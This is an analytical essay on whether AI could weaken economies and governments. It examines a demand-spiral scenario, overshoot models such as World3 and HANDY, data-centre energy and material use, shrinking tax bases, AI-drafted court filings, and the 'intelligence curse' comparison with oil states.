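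The layoffs mostly hit well-paid office workers. The top tenth of earners account for more than half of American consumer spending, according to CitriniResearch, so losing 2 per cent of white-collar jobs might cut spending on non-essentials by 3 or 4 per cent. People who still have jobs save more in case they are next. Some of those laid off take worse jobs and push down pay there, like a product manager who goes from earning $180,000 to $45,000 as an Uber driver.

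In one scenario, unemployment is 10.2 per cent by June 2028 and the S&P 500 share index is 38 per cent below its October 2026 peak. Labour's share of national income has fallen from 56 per cent in 2024 to 46 per cent. Software companies have defaulted on their loans, and investors are beginning to doubt the $13 trillion mortgage market.

Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the essay had helped cause a fall in share prices that week. That shows how worried investors were, but it isn't evidence for the loop. The unemployment figure is also close to the peak that followed the 2008 financial crisis, which the United States survived with its institutions intact. This crisis would be different if, as CitriniResearch claims, the loop has "no natural brake". Even so, the memo ends by saying that "repricing is not the same as collapse".

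### Cheaper goods, owners' spending and new investment

Critics replied that several forces would limit a fall in demand. In *2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026), the trading firm Citadel Securities argued that if AI cuts costs, either prices fall, which lets people buy more with the same pay, or profits rise, which owners can spend or invest. National accounts also record a buyer for everything an economy produces, so output can't boom while total demand collapses.

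The accounting is correct, and it is a good objection to what CitriniResearch calls "Ghost GDP", output that never circulates among households. But in the scenario the boom ends and output itself falls in 2027, which is consistent with the accounting. The accounting also doesn't ensure that firms will use all their capacity, and in 1932 American factories could have made far more than people were buying.

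Spending by owners could make up for sales lost to layoffs. In the ten-firm example, each automated task costs the firms 0.35 in sales to workers and saves their owners 0.70. Ignoring the cost of integration, owners could replace all the lost sales if they spent half of their savings from automation on the same firms' goods. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that owners can't do this when AI saves them less than the firms lose in sales. Rich people also tend to save a larger share of their income than workers do, though their savings may pay for new data centres and the wages of the people who build them.

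In *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes the "Engels' pause", the economist Robert Allen's name for a period in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries when British output per person rose while wages stagnated. Some commentators saw this as support for the Citrini scenario. It supports the fear that workers could miss out on the gains from growth for decades, but it is evidence against the spiral of falling demand, because British demand kept growing. The comparison is imperfect because AI might make wages fall rather than stagnate.

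### Policy and new tasks

Central banks can respond to weak demand by lowering interest rates, and governments by cutting taxes or sending people money. The immediate aim would be to keep total spending up. CitriniResearch correctly objects that cheap credit doesn't make human work more valuable. Whether the spending created jobs would depend on whether people could still do some work better or more cheaply than AI.

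The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that when automation took over existing tasks in the past, the economy also created new ones in which people had the advantage, and this "reinstatement effect" offset much of the loss. CitriniResearch gives the example of cash machines, which made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers for the next twenty years.

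Like Kulveit and colleagues, it then argues that AI could do the new tasks too. This is the strongest part of its case, and the creation of new jobs over the past two centuries can't refute it. Recent history is also less reassuring. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite work by David Autor and colleagues, who found that displacement has intensified over the past four decades and that new work has not always kept pace.

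Citadel Securities adds that replacing large numbers of office workers would take far more computing power. If every firm tried at once, the price of computing would rise until people were cheaper for some tasks. Flight (2026) develops this argument in *The Economics of Intelligence*, saying that shortages of computing and electricity may limit how many workers AI displaces. This limit should hold while the shortages last, but it would weaken if AI needed less computing for the same work.

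Citadel Securities concludes that a lasting fall in demand would require faster adoption of AI, the replacement of nearly all labour, no government response, hardly any new investment and unlimited growth in computing. These conditions seem roughly right for a decline that never ended, but they are too strict for a long and damaging slump, since the Great Depression met none of them in full.

### What would bring the loop gain to 1

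Suppose a first round of layoffs removes $100 of pay. The size of the next round depends on what share of that pay workers fail to replace, how much spending falls for each dollar of lost income, and how much pay firms cut for each dollar of lost sales. The product of these three is the loop gain, *g*. The values below are invented.

| Case | Pay not replaced | Fall in spending per $1 of lost income | Fall in pay per $1 of lost sales | *g* | Total pay lost from an initial $100 |
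|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary layoffs | 0.7 | $0.80 | $0.60 | 0.34 | $151 |
| Firms also respond with more AI | 0.7 | $0.80 | $1.00 | 0.56 | $227 |
| The same, with debt defaults | 0.7 | $1.30 | $1.00 | 0.91 | $1,111 |
| The same, with fewer new jobs | 0.8 | $1.30 | $1.00 | 1.04 | no limit |
| Debt defaults, but better benefits | 0.5 | $1.30 | $1.00 | 0.65 | $286 |

In the first case, the loop increases the original loss by only half. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' study expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7 per cent. If total pay fell by the same percentage, the loop would increase the fall to about 1.1 per cent, which would be hard to notice.

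*g* does not easily reach 1 without debt. If people cut their spending by no more than the income they lose, firms would have to cut pay by more than a dollar for each dollar of lost sales. They might do this if a slump pushed them to adopt AI they had been putting off, but nobody has shown that this would happen on a large scale.

When a household has debts to pay, a pay cut can reduce its other spending by a larger percentage than its income. If a household earns $10,000 a month and owes $4,000 of it on its mortgage and other loans, a 20 per cent pay cut forces it to reduce its other spending by a third, from $6,000 to $4,000. If it stops paying the mortgage, it has more to spend for a while, but the lender takes the loss. Lenders with losses then lend less, including to people and firms whose incomes have not changed.

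CitriniResearch describes how such losses might spread. Private credit funds have lent heavily to software companies on the assumption that customers would keep renewing their subscriptions. Some of that money comes from life insurers, which invest households' retirement savings. In the scenario, when the software companies default, regulators require the insurers to hold more capital, and the insurers have to raise it or sell assets while prices are falling. House prices then drop in cities with many technology and finance workers, and mortgages that were sound when the banks made them begin to look risky.

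Debt also weakens the argument about cheaper goods. The economist Irving Fisher argued in 1933 that falling prices had deepened the Depression, because people's debts stayed the same in dollars while their incomes shrank. An indebted worker whose pay falls by a tenth is worse off even if prices fall by a tenth too.

The gain would probably change over time. In the Citrini scenario, well-paid workers who lose their jobs live on their savings for two or three quarters, so there is a threshold when the savings run out and spending drops. Governments can lower the gain, as the last row of the table shows, if lost tax revenue doesn't stop them from paying. The table leaves out spending by owners and investment in AI, which would reduce *g* further.

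Even a runaway fall in demand would leave factories, data centres and farms intact, so it would be easier to reverse than most of the losses that matter for collapse, as the American recovery from 1933 suggests. The harm to individuals can last longer, since workers who lose their jobs in mass layoffs often earn less for many years.

### What the American data showed in late 2026

If the loop were already strong, unemployment should be rising, and spending and prices should be weak. The evidence on jobs is mixed. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the number of jobs fell by 6,000, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. But the unemployment rate fell to 4.0 per cent because people left the labour force, which had shrunk by a million in a year.

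Carl Weinberg, an economist whom Rainey quotes, called the report "awesomely strong" and thought that employers were running out of people to hire. Some people may also have given up looking for work, in which case the low unemployment rate would understate the damage. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the slowdown in hiring to high interest rates and inflation.

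Hourly pay rose by 3 per cent over the year while prices rose by 3.7 per cent, so an hour's work bought slightly less than before. CitriniResearch had imagined real wages falling in 2026, but as part of a slide towards falling prices. Instead, inflation was high enough that economists still expected the central bank to raise interest rates, according to Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026). A central bank raises rates to restrain demand, so it would be unlikely to do so if it thought demand was collapsing.

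Consumer spending had surged earlier in the year, as Bramwell (2026) notes in *U.S. Consumers Press Pause After Strong Spending Last Quarter*. In October, spending and prices both rose by 0.3 per cent, so people bought about as much as in September. Personal income rose by 0.7 per cent that month, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026), so households as a whole were not holding back for lack of income. They may have been saving because they feared for their jobs, as in the scenario, or just waiting for the holiday sales. One month of data is not enough to tell which.

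The clearest sign of the first link comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks announced job cuts and employers' stated reasons for them. 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese report on the count, gives 142,393 cuts attributed to AI between January and November, up 160 per cent on a year earlier. These were 21 per cent of all announced cuts, but less than one in a thousand American jobs. Total cuts over the same months fell by 41 per cent to 692,510, while hiring plans rose by 36 per cent (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*).

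The figures for AI are rough because they rely on what employers choose to announce. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, and posts it quietly leaves unfilled are not counted. The monthly figures also vary widely. Employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November, more than 16 times as many as in October. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, saying that makers of consumer products and insurers were now citing AI as well as technology companies. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030.

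None of this rules out the scenario, since its recession doesn't start until 2027. National averages are also a poor way to detect the loop early. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest checking whether profits fall during layoffs in industries with many competing firms, such as customer support and software services. That pattern would be evidence of too much automation. Detecting a spiral would require data on individual firms showing that those whose sales fell furthest then replaced the most workers with AI.

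## Whether energy and materials could run short

A shortage of energy or materials would be harder to reverse than a fall in demand, because it would limit what factories could produce however much people wanted to buy. Some researchers think industrial society could fail this way, through overshoot. AI also adds to demand for electricity, water and metals, and its use of them is growing fast.

### How World3 produces a collapse

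The best-known overshoot model is World3, which a team at MIT built for *The Limits to Growth* (1972). It simulates the world from 1900 to 2100 in five linked sectors: population, industrial capital, farming, non-renewable resources and pollution. Two reinforcing loops make the model's economy grow. A larger population has more children, who later become parents, and more factories produce more output to invest in new factories.

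In the standard run, growth uses up the easiest deposits, and extracting each further tonne takes more machinery. Herrington (2021) explains in *Update to Limits to Growth* that industry then has to divert capital to extraction, which leaves less for farms, public services and new factories. Food production and services decline, and then population does too. Doubling the resources in the model only changes the cause of the collapse, because growth continues until pollution becomes the limit.

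Gaya Herrington compared four of the model's scenarios with data on ten variables, such as population, food per person and industrial output.

| Scenario | Result in the model | Variables it matched best |
|---|---|---|
| Past trends continue | Collapse from depletion | 4 |
| The same, with twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Twice the resources and very rapid technical progress | Decline without collapse | 7 |
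| The same technology, with limits on industrial growth and family size | Stable population and welfare | 3 |

The counts add up to more than ten because of ties. All four scenarios stayed fairly close to the data, mainly because they barely diverge before 2020. The comparison also can't show how large the world's resources are, because Herrington measured the fraction remaining since 1900, and the first two scenarios have the same curve on that measure. She concluded that growth would probably stop within a decade or so, but that the data did not show whether a collapse would follow.

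Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, adjusted the model's parameters to fit 50 years of data. This reduced the overall error by 18 per cent compared with the standard run, and the model still projected a collapse caused by resource depletion, starting between 2024 and 2030. But the fit became worse for food, resources and human welfare, and the best-fitting labour force participation rate was 102 per cent, which is impossible. Nebel and colleagues warn that the timing is unreliable. They also say that the equations apply only while the world is growing, because people would reorganise their economies during a collapse.

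In 2026 the International Energy Agency's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* forecast that world electricity use would grow by 3.6 per cent that year. Such growth would be unlikely if an industrial collapse were already under way, though the period in which the collapse was predicted has four years left.

Economists have objected since the 1970s that World3 leaves out prices and the search for substitutes that higher prices encourage. Herrington replies that Robert Solow, one of these critics, expected scarcity to bring higher taxes on resources, whereas governments still subsidise fossil fuels. This answers Solow's point about taxes, but market prices can rise without government action. Jørgen Randers, who helped write *The Limits to Growth*, later accepted that fossil fuels had proved more plentiful than the standard run assumed.

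### Depletion and inequality in HANDY

HANDY, short for Human and Nature Dynamics, is a much simpler model. Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay (2014), in *Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)*, treat people as predators and nature as their prey. Commoners turn nature into a store of wealth. Elites extract nothing themselves, but each one consumes *κ* times as much from the store as a commoner. When the store runs low, commoners start to starve long before elites do. The yearly change in nature, *y*, is

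change in *y* = *γy*(*λ* − *y*) − *δx*<sub>C</sub>*y*

Here *λ* is nature's maximum size, *γ* sets how fast it regrows, *x*<sub>C</sub> is the number of commoners and *δ* is how intensively each of them extracts. Nature regrows fastest at half its maximum size, so one value of *δ* supports the most people.

With no elites, a society that extracts at the ideal rate grows smoothly to its limit. At 2.5 times that rate, it overshoots and settles at a smaller population. At 4 times, it goes through repeated booms and collapses, and at 5.5 times it collapses permanently. Stored wealth makes the overshoot worse, because people can keep eating and having children after natural resources have begun to decline.

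Inequality can cause a collapse even at the ideal rate of extraction. In one run of the model, *κ* is 100, meaning each elite consumes as much as 100 commoners, and the society starts with 100 commoners and 0.001 elites. The number of elites grows by 2 per cent a year while they are well fed, so after 500 years there are still only about 20, and the society looks sustainable. At that rate there would be about 1,000 by year 700, consuming as much as 100,000 commoners on land that can support only 75,000. The commoners die out, then the elites, and nature recovers.

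This result depends on the elites multiplying for centuries while *κ* stays fixed. Motesharrei and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed *κ* is a limitation. Badoual and colleagues cite later work by Akhavan and Yorke, who found that letting some elites become commoners could avert the collapse. The elites also die only because they need the commoners' labour. If machines did that work, the commoners could starve while the elites' wealth survived, which would be closer to absolute disempowerment than to the collapse in the model.

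### Why survival depends on renewable resources

In September 2026, Badoual and colleagues extended a version of HANDY that has only one class. Its four variables are population, renewable resources, non-renewable resources, and the reserves of goods that people have built up. A steady population can exist only if

*B* < *h* < *B* + *C*

*B* is what each person consumes when births equal deaths, *h* is the most that one person can extract from renewable resources, and *C* is nature's capacity. If *h* is less than *B*, people can't live on renewable resources, however plentiful. If *h* is more than *B* + *C*, people extract resources faster than nature can replace them. The table uses *B* = 0.6 and *C* = 1, in the model's own units.

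| Extraction *h* | Steady population | Renewable resources left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | – |
| 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 1.3 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 1.7 | None | – |

The condition doesn't include non-renewable resources. People extract them for as long as anyone is alive, and nothing replaces them, so a steady population is possible only once these resources have run out. A larger stock supports more people for longer, which Badoual and colleagues say can create "an illusion of a steady state". Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee survival, since in some runs the population overshot and died out before settling.

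This argument is strongest for fossil fuels, which people can burn only once. It is weaker for metals, because the model leaves out recycling. It may also be too pessimistic about solar power, since using sunlight today doesn't reduce tomorrow's supply.

### What a late intervention can save

Badoual and colleagues also tested whether a society could save itself at the last moment. In a run heading for collapse, they cut extraction from 2.5 to 1.4. Nature recovered, and the population lasted much longer but still died out because each person consumed too much. When they also cut consumption to a subsistence level, the population survived. A slightly later intervention or slightly smaller cut in extraction would have failed.

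Once the population had stabilised, it could even return to its old habits without collapsing, because it was now much smaller. But recovery was often impossible if the damage to nature's capacity was permanent.

"Survival" here means only that some people remain. Many die before the population stabilises, and Badoual and colleagues say that the cut in consumption would mean spending less on services such as health, education and security. A society that lost enough of these might have collapsed by Tainter's definition, even though it counts as surviving in the model.

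### How much the models assume

Overshoot models often build in the relationships that produce their conclusions. *Carbon, Climate, and Collapse* (2025) adds climate change to the HANDY model and finds that any net carbon emissions eventually destroy society, with collapses between 2394 and 2850. But each run holds carbon emissions per unit of wealth constant for 1,000 years, with no change in technology or policy. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) states that its key equations were chosen because they were easy to work with, and were not fitted to data. It also leaves out trade, substitution and adaptation.

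Badoual and colleagues criticise World3 for having hundreds of variables and thousands of parameters, which nobody could measure accurately. This seems exaggerated, since Roman counts 16 main variables and 80 fixed parameters in it. Badoual and colleagues' own model is easier to understand, but they don't measure its parameters for any real society. A good fit to history wouldn't prove a model right either, as the Easter Island models showed. These models are useful for showing that stored wealth can hide an overshoot and that delay is dangerous. To judge how close AI might bring us to an overshoot, we need figures for the energy and materials it uses.

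### AI's share of electricity

The IEA estimates that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025 and projects 1,000 TWh by 2030, growth of about 16 per cent a year. Much of this is for ordinary computing, but the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* projects that electricity use by AI-focused centres will triple by 2030.

The world used 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, and data centres accounted for about 1.7 per cent of it. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports an IEA forecast of 33,600 TWh for 2030, of which data centres would use about 3 per cent. Their demand would grow by roughly 100 TWh a year. Renewable output should grow by about 1,000 TWh a year over the same period, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*, although other users will want most of it.

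None of this is close to a global overshoot. If data centres' use kept growing by 16 per cent a year after 2030 and total use by 3.6 per cent, their share of total use would reach about 9 per cent in 2040 and a quarter in 2050. This isn't a forecast, but it shows that a small share today doesn't rule out a problem later.

Data centres already use a large share of the electricity in some places. They took 22 per cent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024 and about a quarter of Virginia's in 2023. The 140 data centres proposed in Britain could need 50 gigawatts (GW), 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Developers probably won't build all of them, but grid planners can't tell which will go ahead.

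The main difficulty is often connecting new users and power stations to the grid. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* counts more than 2,500 GW of projects worldwide waiting for a connection. The queue includes wind farms, solar farms and batteries, so it delays new supply as well as new demand. Better use of existing grids and more flexible rules could let up to 1,600 GW connect fairly soon, which suggests much of the shortage is administrative.

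### Chips, water and metals

Computing hardware is also scarce. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked chips, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory and processor into one unit. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists both as bottlenecks, along with gas turbines, transformers and power lines. These are shortages of factories and equipment, so they should ease as manufacturers expand.

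Data centres use water mainly for cooling. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres consumed about 66 billion litres directly in 2023, and that generating their electricity consumed about 12 times as much. American farms withdraw more than 400 billion litres a day for irrigation, so the national total for data centres is small by comparison. But in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. Groundwater that a town draws down may take decades to recover, even if the data centre closes.

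The IEA estimated in 2025 that by 2030 data centres would need copper equal to about 2 per cent of current world demand, and gallium equal to about 11 per cent. China refines nearly all gallium, so a trade dispute is a more likely cause of a shortage than exhausted mines. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, warn that AI companies disclose too little for anyone to calculate the environmental harm precisely.

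### Whether efficiency reduces total use

Suppose better chips and software halve both the electricity an AI task uses and its price. If people then run 40 per cent more tasks, total electricity use falls by 30 per cent. If they run twice as many, it stays the same, and if they run three times as many, it rises by half. Economists call this extra use the rebound effect. When it outweighs the saving, the result is the Jevons paradox that Tainter described. Motesharrei and colleagues assumed that the extra use cancels out the saving.

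Efficiency gains in data centres nearly offset rising demand for most of the 2010s, but demand has since grown faster than efficiency. Eric Masanet and colleagues found that data centres' computing grew about 6.5 times between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose by only about 6 per cent. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that AI-focused data centres used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Schön and colleagues note that Google's emissions were 51 per cent higher in 2024 than in 2019, despite more efficient operations and more renewable power.

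These figures show that efficiency has recently been too weak a balancing feedback to stop total use from growing. They don't prove that efficiency itself increased use, because better models would have attracted more users anyway. AI could also help other industries save energy, but in 2026 its own energy demand was growing faster than such applications were being deployed (Eco-Business, *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*).

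### Whether AI could outbid everyone else

In the reinforcing loop, companies would spend their income from AI on more computing, which would bring in more income. At each round, data centres would take power and equipment that other people needed, because they could afford to pay more. As a rough example, if an AI chip rents for $2 an hour and uses 1.3 kilowatts including cooling, it earns about $1.50 per kilowatt-hour. An aluminium smelter that uses 14 kilowatt-hours to make a kilogram of metal worth $2.80 earns 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the price of electricity rose from 5 cents to 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the smelter might close, while the data centre would still spend only about a tenth of its revenue on electricity.

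There is evidence for the early links in the loop. The major AI providers' revenue grew fivefold in a year, according to the IEA, and investment by five technology companies now exceeds what the world spends on oil and gas production. Eco-Business reports that orders for gas turbines to power data centres rose by 70 per cent in 2025. It is less clear that AI's earnings pay for the expansion, since the IEA lists capital among the things companies are scrambling for. The loop would weaken if investors lost confidence.

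The IEA has barely changed its forecast for 2030 since 2025, despite the surge in investment. This is the strongest sign that balancing feedbacks are working. When turbines and transformers are scarce, extra spending mostly raises their price, because manufacturers can't immediately make more. High prices then encourage manufacturers to expand and AI companies to economise. Some developers avoid the grid by burning gas on site, which relieves the local shortage but adds to carbon emissions.

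Public opposition slows construction more directly. Data Center Watch, a research project, counted $64 billion of American data centre projects that local opponents had blocked or delayed in the two years to March 2025. Ireland's grid operator in effect stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin in 2022. These responses may come late, because a data centre can be ready years before the power lines it needs. In the meantime, households may face higher bills or even blackouts, and utilities may have to wait for transformers that data centres also need.

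This loop could cause a collapse only if AI took enough energy to stop farms, hospitals and water systems from working, and governments let it. That is implausible at 3 per cent of the world's electricity, though a poor country with a weak grid could suffer serious harm much sooner. Much of the damage should also be reversible, because operators can switch off a data centre and free its power for other users. Switching off data centres would be harder if farms, hospitals and water systems depended on AI.

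## Whether governments lose the means and motive to act

Most remedies for falling demand or scarce electricity depend on a government that can collect taxes, pay benefits and enforce rules. AI could weaken this state capacity by shrinking the tax base or by giving officials more work than they can handle. AI could also leave a government rich and competent but with less reason to look after its citizens.

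### Taxes when wages shrink

About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). Payroll taxes raise about 36 per cent of federal tax revenue. Individual income tax raises another 49 per cent, about a fifth of which comes from business and investment income.

Suppose a country's total income is 100. Workers earn 60, which the government taxes at 30 per cent, and owners of capital earn 40, which it taxes at 15 per cent. The government collects 18 + 6 = 24. If automation moves 20 from workers to owners, it collects 12 + 9 = 21. The table shows how much the economy would have to grow to bring revenue back to 24, or how much the government would have to raise the tax on capital income without growth.

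| Labour income | Capital income | Revenue | Growth needed | Capital tax rate needed instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 24 | – | 15% |
| 40 | 60 | 21 | 14% | 20% |
| 20 | 80 | 18 | 33% | 22.5% |
| 0 | 100 | 15 | 60% | 24% |

Even if wages disappeared, a 24 per cent tax on capital would maintain revenue, and that is a lower rate than workers paid at the start. But the table leaves out the cost of supporting people who lose their pay. In the second row, workers have lost 14 after tax. If the government replaced half of that, it would need revenue of 31, and the economy would have to grow by 48 per cent to provide it. A country that bought its AI from abroad could be worse off still, because its revenue would fall to 18 if the extra 20 went to foreign companies that it couldn't tax.

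Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, prove that the most a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of output, approaches zero as capital's share of income approaches one. They recommend relying more on consumption taxes, which people pay whether they live on wages, dividends or benefits, and which don't discourage companies from investing.

Consumption taxes would work less well if AI systems ran companies themselves and put nearly all the income into more data centres and power stations. Korinek and Lockwood treat taxing such systems as a harvesting problem, because whatever people take now can't grow. In a simple version of the problem, the best yearly tax on the systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4 per cent. If the capital grew by 10 per cent a year before tax, it would grow by about 6 per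 cent after tax, and so would the revenue.

Until then, Korinek and Lockwood oppose taxes on robots and computing power, whereas Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas want a tax on every automated task. The two pairs disagree less than it seems, because Korinek and Lockwood consider only how to raise money and set aside taxes meant to change what firms do. (Korinek also has an unpaid advisory role at the AI company Anthropic, which had no input into the analysis.)

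Governments have rebuilt their tax systems before. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, cites the modern income tax in the early twentieth century and value added taxes in the second half of that century. He describes each as a response to a major economic shift, though sometimes a late one. Lost revenue therefore looks solvable if legislatures act in time and owners can't move their income where it can't be taxed. AI can't have reduced revenue by much so far, because it had changed total employment very little by 2026.

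### Courts and agencies with too much to read

AI has made it easy to write a lawsuit or a complaint, but officials still have to read it. *The New Pro Se* (2026) reports that the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer in US federal civil cases rose from 11.33 per cent before generative AI to 16.94 per cent afterwards. The rise accelerated, as one would expect if more people were gradually adopting the tools.

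*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) gives a better reason to suspect that AI contributed to the rise in self-representation. The rise was largest in the kinds of case that take a lot of drafting. There was no rise in California's small-claims courts, where people start a case with a one-page form and lawyers are not allowed to appear. Other gradual changes could still have contributed.

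Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that among the Santa Clara County complaints examined, the share with signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* adds that San Francisco's share was similar and that the figures exclude debt-collection cases. These shares are uncertain because one detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 per cent of the same complaints depending on its settings. The Stanford researchers calibrated their estimate using filings in which judges had found invented citations.

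The increase is partly good because some of these lawsuits come from people with good claims who could not have afforded a lawyer. But judges have begun to complain about others. In September 2026, three Florida appeal judges criticised a family lawyer for using AI to produce "frivolous, scattershot arguments" (Wilkins, 2026, *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad*). In British Columbia, Justice Susan Griffin warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to irrelevant AI filings (Mach, 2026, *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings*).

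Other institutions have similar trouble. TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer’* reports that British councils and other public bodies are receiving more and longer complaints without any extra budget, and that their staff mostly blame chatbots. In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, limited each researcher to six applications a year after one had submitted more than 40 in a single round. The main preprint server for computer science stopped accepting review articles that had not already passed peer review.

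A small increase in work can cause a large backlog. Suppose a complaints office can handle 1,000 complaints a month and receives 900. AI then increases the number it receives by 20 per cent, to 1,080, and makes each complaint take 10 per cent longer to read, so the office can handle only 909. Its backlog grows by 171 a month, or about 2,050 a year. These figures are invented, but a small increase in work could push any office with little spare capacity past the point where its backlog starts to grow.

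### Public services that use AI well

The staff in this example would have to work about 19 per cent faster to keep up, and AI might help them do so. In a British government trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's AI assistant and estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6 per cent of a working day. A separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found no good evidence that its staff had become more productive. Models have improved greatly since then, so both results may understate what AI can do now.

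During the Covid-19 pandemic, Togo's government used machine learning on satellite images and phone records to decide who should get emergency cash. Emily Aiken and colleagues estimated that this wrongly excluded 4 to 21 per cent fewer poor people than the geographic methods the government had considered. A full register of households' circumstances would have done better, but Togo didn't have one. AI may therefore add most to state capacity where officials have little other information.

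An agency that relies on AI also depends on the company that supplies it. In May 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. The court later decided to switch to German open-source software. The dispute did not involve AI, and the court could find another email system. An agency whose staff had forgotten how to assess claims without AI would find it harder to change suppliers.

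### The claim that AI destroys institutions

Law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) go much further in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, calling current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as universities, the press and the rule of law. They argue that AI erodes expertise, cuts short decision-making and isolates people from one another. In *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, Hendrix (2026), who interviewed them, explains that they blame the design of AI systems and not necessarily their misuse.

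In an abstract reprinted in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, objects that Hartzog and Silbey seem to compare AI with institutions as they ought to work. Real courts are slow and expensive, and many people's alternative to imperfect legal advice from AI is no advice at all. Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell, thinks this partly misses the point, since Hartzog and Silbey care about the norms that hold an institution together as well as the services it delivers. But he adds that those norms were weakening long before AI, and he compares AI to an accelerant poured over a house already on fire.

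Perlman's objection is a good one, and Hartzog and Silbey's prediction of destruction goes well beyond their evidence. Their point about decisions is more persuasive. An official who handles cases one at a time may notice that a rule is producing absurd results, and can say so. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, the welfare agency automatically calculated debts by averaging people's yearly income, and staff no longer checked each case. The government eventually had to refund about 470,000 debts. The software was far simpler than modern AI. Courts and journalists helped end the scheme, but that took more than four years.

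### Oil states and the intelligence curse

A government with plenty of money and capable staff may still neglect its people if it no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights.

Some states already get most of their income from a resource such as oil. Political scientists call them "rentier states". Their rulers can keep taxes low and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, so they have less need to bargain with everyone else. In *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine predict that AI will put countries that now rely on their workers in the same position, because once AI produces most of the revenue, spending on education or health will no longer earn the state a return.

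Drago and Laine expect this curse to be stronger than the one that affects oil states. Oil can run out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs human officials and soldiers. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd or stand aside while it overthrows the government, and automated forces would remove that restraint.

### The evidence from oil

Ross's (2013) review of the research, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. But Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, had found no general tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy. They used data going back to 1800 and accounted for lasting differences between countries, such as culture and geography.

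Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate from 1940 to 1980. After 1980, the other countries did so more than twice as often. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil income per person as producers, the other countries did so five times as often.

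They attribute the change to who received the profits. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from developing countries' oil. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to give them better terms. So Haber and Menaldo's conclusion holds for most of the two centuries they studied, but not for the decades when governments controlled the oil money.

In 2026 AI companies kept most of their revenue, as the oil companies once did. If the comparison holds, the threat to accountability would grow as governments replaced lost wage taxes with money from AI companies, but they would need that money to support people without work. Consumption taxes might weaken accountability less because citizens would still see that they were paying.

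Experimental evidence suggests that taxing people makes them demand more of their government. *The participation dividend of taxation* describes a trial in a large Congolese city, in which the government collected property tax in a random selection of 356 neighbourhoods. Although only 11.6 per cent of owners in the taxed neighbourhoods paid, residents there were about 5 percentage points (31 per cent) more likely to attend a town hall meeting or submit an evaluation of the government.

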